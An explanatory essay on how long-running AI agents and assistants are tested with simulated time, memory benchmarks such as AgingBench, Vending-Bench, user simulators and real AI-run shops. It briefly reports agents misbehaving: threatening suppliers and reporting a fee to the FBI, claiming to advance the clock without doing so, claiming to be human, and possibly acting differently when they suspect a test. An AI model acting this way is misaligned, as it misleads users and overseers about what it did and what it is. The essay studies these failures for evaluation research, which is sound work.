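Most of the models called the clock mainly when the prompt omitted the date. The four that showed their reasoning called it in 157 of 168 replies when the date was missing and in 30 of 168 when it was included. But looking up the date often didn't change the advice. Once the appointment had passed, 42 of 92 replies still treated it as upcoming even though the model had checked the clock.

Of these models' 346 replies with visible reasoning, 342 mentioned in the reasoning that the appointment had passed, but the answer in 116 of those still told the user to prepare for it. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning mentioned that 6 May had passed, but its answer told the user to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow.

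DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B produced 111 of those 116 contradictions, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in 84 replies. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

The table compares matched replies after the appointment date, first when the models had only the clock tool and then when they also had added information.

| Added information | Matched pairs | Still treated as upcoming, clock tool only | Still treated as upcoming, with the information |
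|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| A clock reading placed before the reply | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| A note saying that the appointment date has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

The note removed this error but may have led the model to make another, which was to assume that the user had attended the appointment. In 102 of 189 replies, the model used wording associated with a completed appointment, although nothing in the record showed whether the user had attended. The word search behind this count also included cautious mentions, so fewer replies may have made the assumption.

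### A missed date is not deterioration

These failures can look like a decline in a before-and-after comparison even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. One day before the appointment, all 40 replies in a matched set correctly treated it as upcoming. Thirty days after it, 17 of the 40 still wrongly treated it as upcoming. A model that always called the appointment upcoming would score 100% before the date and zero after it.

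Setting the simulated clock back is a simple way to check why a model's advice has become wrong. If the model only failed to act on the date, its advice will be right again as soon as the earlier date returns, but the errors will remain if it lost a fact from its memory or settled into a bad habit.

A longer gap can also produce more errors without any deterioration in the model. When Su and colleagues placed the clock reading before the reply, the number of stale answers rose from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days. The models did nothing during the extra 90 days, so the rise must be a response to the later date in the prompt. When the models had to fetch the date themselves, the number of stale answers was almost the same for both gaps, at 34 and 35 of 55.

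The researchers suggest that models read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as relative to the new date. That could explain stale advice after either gap, but it's not obvious why stale advice would be more common after the longer gap.

A team can find this kind of failure in minutes by asking the same question at several simulated dates. This won't show how the assistant would behave after 120 days of daily use, because the software would also save, rewrite and delete memories during that time.

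### Running the sessions back to back

If an assistant's software updates its memory after every session, the tester can run the next session immediately, unless the software also runs overnight tasks, such as deleting old entries.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this shortcut with its benchmark, AgingBench. The benchmark feeds an assistant a series of dated conversations, and the memory system updates its store after each one. At set checkpoints, the researchers freeze the memory and have the model answer questions about the user. The main histories contain 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens, with ten checkpoints from session 8 onwards. Others contain 200 sessions and about 444,000 tokens.

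The study covers over 400 runs with ten memory systems and six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Its six settings include a personal assistant, a research assistant and a software developer's helper. Fixed rules score each answer against a known key, so the scores don't depend on a judge model.

Zhu and colleagues sort the failures into four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | What brings it closer |
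|---|---|---|
| Compression | Writing or rewriting the memory drops a detail | Memory updates |
| Interference | The detail is still stored, but similar ones crowd it out | Similar details |
| Revision | The agent gives an old value after the user has changed it | Changes to that value |
| Maintenance | A change to the system, such as a new model, causes it to lose stored facts | Changes to the system |

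Results vary widely between memory systems. The next table compares five systems, all using GPT-6 Luna. Naive RAG stores every exchange and searches for relevant ones. The self-managed system keeps a notebook that the model edits after each session. Summarize rewrites everything into one summary each time. Consolidating keeps the latest session in full and merges the older ones into a summary. SimpleMem extracts short notes and searches them.

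| Memory system | Facts missing by session 50 | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored, in points | Changed details answered with another version | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0% | 37 | 54% | 0% |
| Self-managed | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18% |
| Summarize | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24% |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 | 9% | 0% |

Large losses over 50 sessions aren't inevitable. No system was best in every column, but SimpleMem came fairly close, and Claude Haiku 5.5 with a self-managed notebook still answered 92% of the factual questions correctly at session 50.

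A better model helped when the model itself handled the whole history in its context. GPT-4o mini's accuracy there fell from 93% to 8%, while GPT-6 Luna's fell only from almost 100% to 94%. But a better model didn't help with Consolidating, which left all five models in that comparison with an accuracy of 8% or less.

The "model swap" column shows the results of having GPT-4o mini take over the memory updates from GPT-6 Luna at session 30. Upgrades could also do harm. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from the older Haiku 4.5, the system lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it did without the change. A team that simulates months of sessions with one model would miss such losses, even if its users go through several upgrades in that time.

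A model's recall can get worse as a detail changes more times, even when nothing is missing from the context. In the 200-session histories, GPT-6 Luna had access to every past conversation. It named a detail's latest value correctly 94% of the time after 6 versions and 83% after 30. Its accuracy at counting the versions fell from 92% to 6%.

### How one fact disappeared

One case study shows why a test may need many sessions to reveal a failure. In session 4, a user mentioned being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence. GPT-6 Luna rewrote its summary after every session, and the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 to 93% at session 30. Every summary from session 31 to 35 ran over the word limit, so the software cut the excess from the end, and by session 35 the line was gone.

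A test that stopped at session 25 would have found nothing wrong. The risk was probably low while the line stayed near the middle, then rose sharply once the line neared the end, unlike the constant risk in the earlier compaction example. This failure builds up with the number of rewrites, which don't need to be a day apart.

GPT-4o mini lost the same fact in a different way. Its notebook recorded VelvetEssence as a shop, and by session 12 the model was answering with a neighbour's favourite cosmetics brand. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5, which no longer included the correct brand.

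### Locating the fault

The same wrong answer can come from a bad write, a bad search or a misreading of the right text. To separate these, Zhu and colleagues replace parts of the system with an oracle, a perfect substitute that uses the answer key. They compare three conditions:

- the system works as usual
- an oracle fetches everything relevant from the system's own store
- an oracle supplies the relevant passages from the original conversations

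Suppose the agent answers 60% of questions correctly on its own, 80% with perfect retrieval and 97% with the original passages. Retrieval then accounts for 20 points of error. Writing to the store accounts for another 17, because those answers were in the conversations but couldn't be recovered from the store. For the remaining 3 points, the model had the evidence and still answered wrongly. The oracle also supplies the competing details, so the model still has to choose between them.

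In one test, a user's budgeting app worked with ZephyrBank, and a friend's app worked with StarlingBank. Six of seven memory systems gave the friend's bank as the answer. Perfect retrieval corrected the mistake in three of them. The other three had dropped ZephyrBank or failed to record which app it belonged to, so better retrieval couldn't help, and they recovered only when given the original passages. Zhu and colleagues present these results as a guide to which stage needs repair, and don't claim that they divide the causes exactly.

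Oracles could also help check whether the simulation fails for the same reasons as a real deployment. A team could label some facts in conversations from a real deployment and apply the same substitutions there. If the simulated failures came mainly from writing and the real ones mainly from retrieval, the simulation would be speeding up a different problem from the main one in deployment.

### What the generated sessions leave out

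AgingBench gets an unambiguous answer key by planting facts in generated conversations. The researchers rewrote the surrounding dialogue so that nothing else the user says about their own life could answer a question. Real users repeat themselves, contradict themselves and mention important things in passing, which could make facts easier or harder to remember.

The assistant's replies in the history are also written in advance, so the history is off-policy. When an agent names the wrong brand at a checkpoint, the user never sees the answer. A real user might correct it, and the right brand could then be stored in memory. Or the mistake might go unnoticed and be stored as a fact. The benchmark can't show either outcome, or any gradual change in how the person uses the assistant.

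The 50-session histories also pack in the competing details of 200 sessions, which makes interference occur earlier without adding memory updates. A system that rewrites its summary after every session does so 50 times in these histories, compared with 200 in the longer ones. Interference therefore builds up faster relative to rewrites than it normally would, and the results at session 50 don't correspond to any single point in ordinary use. Comparing them with each system's results at session 200 of a normally spaced history would show how much this matters.

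The agents' accuracy on the direct questions is probably higher than it would be in practice, because asking "Who is my current nutritionist?" tells the agent what to look for. When the agents instead had to do a task that depended on the same fact, such as writing an email to the nutritionist, accuracy fell across the systems tested. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

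Nobody has yet compared AgingBench's results with records from deployed assistants, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future work. The method is cheap enough to make the comparison worthwhile. Running GPT-6 Luna with the notebook through 18 histories of 50 sessions each cost about $3.30, not counting answers reused from earlier runs. At one session a day, those 900 sessions would take nearly two and a half years.

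### Advancing a simulated world

Unlike these two procedures, a simulated world can respond to what the agent does. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a vending-machine business for up to several months of simulated time. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day. It researched products, emailed suppliers, set prices and directed a second agent that stocked the machine. Each action advanced the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning.

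Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours. The longest run covered 222 simulated days, so simulated time probably passed 500 to 1,000 times faster than real time. This ratio isn't an acceleration factor for any failure, because it doesn't compare the simulated business with a real one.

The results for five of the models show how unreliable the agents were. The amounts are the agent's final cash plus the value of its unsold stock, from five runs per model.

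| Model | Mean | Worst run | Mean day sales stopped | Mean day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

A person who ran the business for five hours finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did much better, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with less money than it started with.

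Many of the breakdowns began when a supplier's email gave an expected arrival date and the agent assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had already arrived. When the second agent couldn't find them, the first tried to fix a problem that waiting a few hours would have solved. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, convinced that a supplier had cheated it, threatened "total nuclear legal intervention". Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early in one run, but hundreds of messages later it noticed that the delivery had come after its attempt to restock, and it started selling again.

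These failures required a delivery but not a long run. Sonnet's FBI run lasted only about 18 simulated days. If early and late deliveries are equally risky, a team could measure that risk with many short simulations with one delivery each.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up. An agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes elsewhere. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, but with so few data points the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, which is too wide to show whether the two are related. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled, so a full memory can't be the only cause.

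A simulated day is also a poor measure of how much work an agent has done. The run that lasted 222 days had at most 2,000 messages, or about 9 a day. Sonnet's FBI run used 1,076 messages in about 18 days, or roughly 60 a day. An agent that keeps skipping to the next morning can reach day 200 having done very little. Without the $2 fee, GPT-4o mini seemed to get stuck skipping days instead of selling more.

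The simulated world changes only in the ways its designers chose. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails, and a formula set each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the time of year. The formula has no term for past visits, so if the machine stands empty for a month, customers return at the usual rate as soon as the agent restocks it. Real customers might not. The simulation can therefore show how an agent handles its own mistakes, but not how a business loses its customers' trust.

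Newer models have replaced all of those tested. The breakdowns still show what can go wrong, but their frequency is not reliable evidence about current agents.

### When the model doubts the clock

In its worst run, o3-mini wrote that it would "advance the simulation to the next day", then kept saying this without calling the tool that skips to the next day. It went about 1,300 messages without a successful tool call. The wording suggests that o3-mini was treating the business as a simulation, although the tool may have prompted the phrase. There is no evidence that treating it as a simulation caused the failure.

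If an agent recognizes that it is in a simulation, the results could shift in either direction. An agent that thinks no real supplier will read its emails may threaten people more freely, while one that suspects a test may behave better than it would in a real business. An agent that recognizes the simulation may also try to maximize its final score, for example by refusing to buy stock as the end approaches, whereas real operators have no final day to plan for.

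A model might also treat the business as real but reject the date. It could then treat an expired appointment as upcoming, or waste steps trying to confirm what day it is. Disbelief probably doesn't explain most of the stale advice that Su and colleagues found, because the models nearly always acknowledged in their reasoning that the appointment had passed. But the latest dates in that study were only months after the booking, and a clock set years ahead might be harder to believe.

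Access to the real internet makes the problem worse. The Vending-Bench agents used a live search engine while their simulated calendar moved ahead. A date in February 2025, the month the paper came out, appears in one run. If the 222-day run began at about the same time, its simulated calendar ended around September, but the search engine could return nothing written after the run was carried out. An agent looking for recent prices or news could notice that the results stopped before its simulated date.

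This mismatch between the simulated and real dates grows with every simulated day. If it makes an agent suspicious, the agent will behave normally at first and strangely later, just as it would if a failure were building up. A tester could tell these causes apart by running the same business twice, once from today's date to 222 days ahead and once from 222 days ago to today. If accumulated work causes the decline, both runs should get worse after about the same number of simulated days. If the date mismatch causes it, the agent should behave most strangely at the end of the first run and the beginning of the second.

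## What cannot run faster than real time?

A simulated business can skip to the next morning because its suppliers and customers are programs. In a real deployment, an agent may have to wait for a manager to approve a purchase, a parcel to arrive or a customer to reply, and a faster model doesn't shorten those waits.

Suppose a deployment lasts 30 days, and the model spends 3 of them computing and 27 waiting for people and outside systems. A model ten times faster would compute for 0.3 days, so the deployment would still take 27.3 days. Even a model that computed instantly would have to wait 27 days, so speeding up the model can't make the deployment more than about 1.11 times as fast (30/27).

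In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the time and the model becomes s times faster, the whole deployment speeds up by this factor:

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

The result can't exceed 1/w. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists usually apply to programs in which only some of the work can run on several processors at once.

To speed up the test further, the tester has to replace the people and outside systems the agent waits for with simulations that reply instantly. For example, if the agent waits 15 days for people and 12 for outside systems, simulating both would remove those waits.

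| What the tester changes | Length of the test | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 days | 1 |
| Model ten times faster | 27.3 days | 1.1 |
| Simulated outside systems | 18 days | 1.7 |
| Simulated people | 15 days | 2 |
| Simulated people and systems | 3 days | 10 |
| Simulated people and systems, model ten times faster | 7 hours | 100 |

Large speedups are possible only when the test contains no real people or services. A simulation can safely skip some waits, such as a three-day delivery during which nothing else happens. But a customer who waits three days for an answer may be angry by the time it arrives, and the simulation has to reproduce that change accurately.

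### A thousand copies for one day

A tester can also run many copies of the agent at once. A thousand copies running for one day and one copy running for 1,000 days both add up to 1,000 days of operation. If the chance of failure is the same every day, the short runs are a good substitute for the long one. But suppose a failure can't happen in the first 20 days and then has a 5% chance of happening each day. The table shows how many failures to expect if each copy stops when it fails.

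| Arrangement | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| 1,000 copies for 1 day | 0 |
| 50 copies for 20 days | 0 |
| 40 copies for 25 days | 9 |
| 1 copy for up to 1,000 days | 1 |

The thousand one-day runs would also look reassuring. With no failures in 1,000 days, a tester who assumed a constant hazard could be 95% confident that it was below about 0.3% a day. The tester would conclude that fewer than 9% of deployments fail within 30 days, when the true figure is 40%. Running more one-day copies would only increase the tester's confidence in this wrong estimate.

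The single long run is also a poor design, because it yields only one failure, typically within a few weeks of day 20. Parallel copies help measure the hazard after day 20, but they can't shorten the first 20 days. A tester could save one agent's state on day 20 and start many copies from there, but can't copy the customer who has dealt with that agent for 20 days.

Whether the 20 days can be shortened depends on what causes the failure. If the agent's own steps cause it, the agent may be computing for only two of those days, and good simulations of everyone else could remove the other 18. If a customer's growing trust causes it, that trust may take the full 20 days to develop.

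ByteDance's Seed team compared long runs with repeated short ones in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks, either continuously for 12 hours or in six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. The short attempts scored lower even though only the best of six counted, because the agent lost its files and its record of earlier feedback at each restart. The experiment measured progress rather than failure, but restarting would also have erased any early mistake in those files.

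### How well do simulated users stand in for people?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer requests for an airline and an online shop, and a language model usually plays the customer. The people played the customer on the same 165 tasks as the simulators, with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

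The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. That gap could grow over a longer job. If a job needed five such conversations to succeed, and their outcomes were independent, the agent would finish it 10% of the time with people and 29% with the easiest simulator.

Simulators tended to be more cooperative than people. They volunteered more details early and rarely pushed back when something went wrong. The table compares people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

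| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers counted these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. They also combined several measures into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

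Telling a user simulator to be less polite isn't enough to make it realistic. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tested it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to those of people, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

Simulated users also gave the agent better reviews. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and expressed more willingness to use it again. A long test would need to simulate willingness to return accurately, because a business can lose customers gradually even if most of their requests succeed. If simulated customers keep coming back after poor service, the test won't show that loss.

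*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the model that simulates the user can change an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. On 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took the place of the simulated users in 18 of the tasks, chosen to range from easy to hard. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed every time with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with US participants.

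Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by their results in five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. Chance doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% as easily, because the average success rate across all tasks was above 60%. If simulators make some tasks look too hard and others too easy, no single correction will fix the results.

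The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Who played the customer | Customer at fault | Agent at fault | Both at fault | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.2% | 24.5% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Simulated users | 40.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 8.9% |

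A team that relied on the simulated conversations would spend much of its time fixing the agent's own errors. When the users were people, more failures began with a misunderstanding or with the user following an instruction only partly. These samples are small, but they suggest some failures people cause would be hard to find with simulated users.

A simulator may also represent some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results matched the second group less closely.

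Even the human participants in these studies were role-playing. They followed assigned instructions, risked none of their own money and dealt with the agent only briefly. A simulator that matched them perfectly would be a good stand-in for a new customer, but we still wouldn't know whether it behaved like someone who had used the same agent for three months.

### Simulating the software around an agent

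The software an agent uses is easier to copy than a person, but the agent's actions change it. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or alter files, databases and online services, and it may be impossible to rebuild all of these exactly. Letting an unreleased model use the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried to get around this by simulating the tools. Their method, Deployment Simulation, forecasts how a new model will behave by having it regenerate replies in old conversations. They took about 120,000 runs from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each, which GPT-5.4 had originally completed. Whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, GPT-5.4 supplied a simulated result.

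The simulator could use four kinds of help:

- the record of the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received the real and simulated versions of the final turn, in random order, and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

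That is a large improvement, but the simulator and the judge used the same underlying model and may have overlooked the same mistakes. A more direct check is to compare how often an agent misbehaves with simulated tools and with real ones. When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs, its rates of various kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real data. Williams and colleagues also give forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no real-world results to compare them with.

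The test also covers only the final turn, so the simulator's mistakes have little time to accumulate. If each simulated result had a 0.5% chance of contradicting an earlier one, a run with 10 tool calls would have about a 5% chance of containing a contradiction, and a run with 500 would have about a 92% chance. The original record also becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old model's.

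Much of the simulator's help comes from replies that real services gave in real time, recorded in the past runs and the database. These include failures such as lost connections, which Williams and colleagues consider important because unexpected tool errors often lead to misbehaviour. A team testing an agent with a new service wouldn't have these records, so it would need to collect some in real time first.

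### Trust, attachment and habit

Users may change more slowly than any other part of a chat assistant's deployment. Someone who starts by checking every answer may gradually stop, or may come to rely on the assistant for company. A tester can instruct a simulated user to act as if it has grown attached, but the tester then has to choose how quickly attachment grows, and finding the real rate requires observing people.

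*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

At the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores.

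This result doesn't support treating heavy daily use as a faster version of long-term use. Participants chose how far to go beyond the five-minute minimum, so those who were already becoming dependent may have chosen to talk for longer. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, so they can't tell which came first.

The trial also provides little evidence about how a habit forms. Average use stayed close to five minutes a day throughout, roughly what the researchers had asked for. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), each participant received $100 for completing the study, so many may have returned each day for the payment.

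*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effects of intensity and time. The researchers changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

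A test that measured only how much participants enjoyed their first conversation would have missed how their feelings changed later. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But participants' sadness at ending their conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

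Some effects appeared only after repeated use. After four weeks, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship than those who had talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. In the single-conversation trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Beliefs about whether AI is conscious differed by 4.9 points after repeated use and 0.9 after one conversation.

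Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking version of the model and lower with the most extreme one. Using the most extreme version as a substitute for more time would therefore have produced less attachment than using the moderate one.

These results are good evidence that one intense conversation can't replace a month of ordinary ones. They don't show whether the delay comes from the number of conversations or the number of days. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are less reliable than comparisons within each one.

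A further trial could randomly assign people to have the same 20 conversations over one day, one week or four weeks. Researchers would measure attachment at the same interval after each person's last conversation. If it were about the same in all three groups, testers could safely shorten the schedule, but if it were much higher in the four-week group, they would have to keep the four-week schedule.

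The two trials, each a month long, also had different results for personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations led to slightly less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, while Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations led to more reliance than political ones. The trials used different models, comparisons and questionnaires, so both results could be right. But a simulated user built to match one trial might fail to reproduce the result of the other.

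### A real shop and a simulated one

Backlund and Petersson created the simulated vending business in Vending-Bench. They also founded Andon Labs, which has put AI agents in charge of real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude managed the stock, set the prices and tried to avoid bankruptcy.

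Anthropic later reported that the agent lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees also talked it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Vending-Bench couldn't have produced that last failure, even over years of simulated time, because a formula determines what its customers buy and they can't ask for discounts.

This comparison doesn't measure how inaccurate the simulation was, because the real shop used a different model from any in the Vending-Bench results above, and its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent's limits. The agent might have given fewer absurd discounts in an ordinary office. But the shop did reveal something the simulation's designers had left out.

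Anthropic and Andon Labs then upgraded the shop's model and added a second agent to manage it. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Because they changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the manager helped.

In 2026, Andon Labs opened a larger shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and two human employees to manage. The founders want to see what the agent can't handle and use what they learn to improve benchmarks.

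By August, Luna, an AI store manager, had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote and first had to be reminded of it. The memory failure might have appeared in a simulation, but the employee's lateness took 23 real shifts to unfold. A simulated employee could work 23 shifts in a minute, but the designer would have to decide how often that employee was late and how they responded to warnings.

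The lease alone will cost $270,000 over three years, and at the end Andon Labs will have the history of one shop. That is enough to discover new kinds of failure, but not to estimate how often they happen. A sensible use of such a shop is to find what a simulation lacks, add it, and run the improved simulation many times.

### Forecasting from the early hours

A tester who can't speed up a long run can instead watch the beginning and forecast the rest. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* tried this with five models, running them for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including software engineering, mathematical proofs and games, with three runs per model and task. It recorded the best score the agent had reached so far and averaged it over all the tasks.

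These averages closely followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average score after t hours, S_max is the level at which the score would eventually flatten out, t_mid is the time to reach half that level, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the remaining 5.5. The typical error was below one point out of 100 for all five models.

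That is accurate, but the scores didn't change much in those last hours. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, and its average rose from 48.1 at hour 6 to 51.3 at hour 12, so even a forecast of no further progress would have been only about three points too low.

The forecast also covered less than twice the time the researchers had already observed. They ran some models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and for 72 hours on 18 tasks, and the same type of curve fitted those results well. But they fitted it to the complete runs, so the good fit doesn't show that the first few hours can predict hour 72.

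A bigger problem for our purpose is that a best-so-far score can never fall. If an agent scored 60 at hour 5 and destroyed its work at hour 9, its score would still be 60 at hour 12. *EdgeBench* therefore measures how agents improve over a long run and can't show how often they break down. The average also hides the scores on individual tasks, which may stay flat for hours and then jump. Because programs provide the feedback, the runs don't include the days a real agent might spend waiting for people.

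Forecasting a failure requires something measurable that changes before the failure happens. In the AgingBench case where an assistant forgot its user's favourite skincare brand, the line about the brand drifted towards the end of the summary for many sessions before the software cut it. Extrapolating from its positions at sessions 8 and 30 puts it at the end by about session 33, close to when it disappeared. Tracking the line's position could therefore have given a warning that counting wrong answers would not. But this is one example chosen with hindsight, and a tester would have needed to know in advance what to track.

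Human attachment may show fewer early signs. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most of the increase in sadness at ending the conversations came in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. A forecast based on the first three weeks would probably have missed most of that increase.
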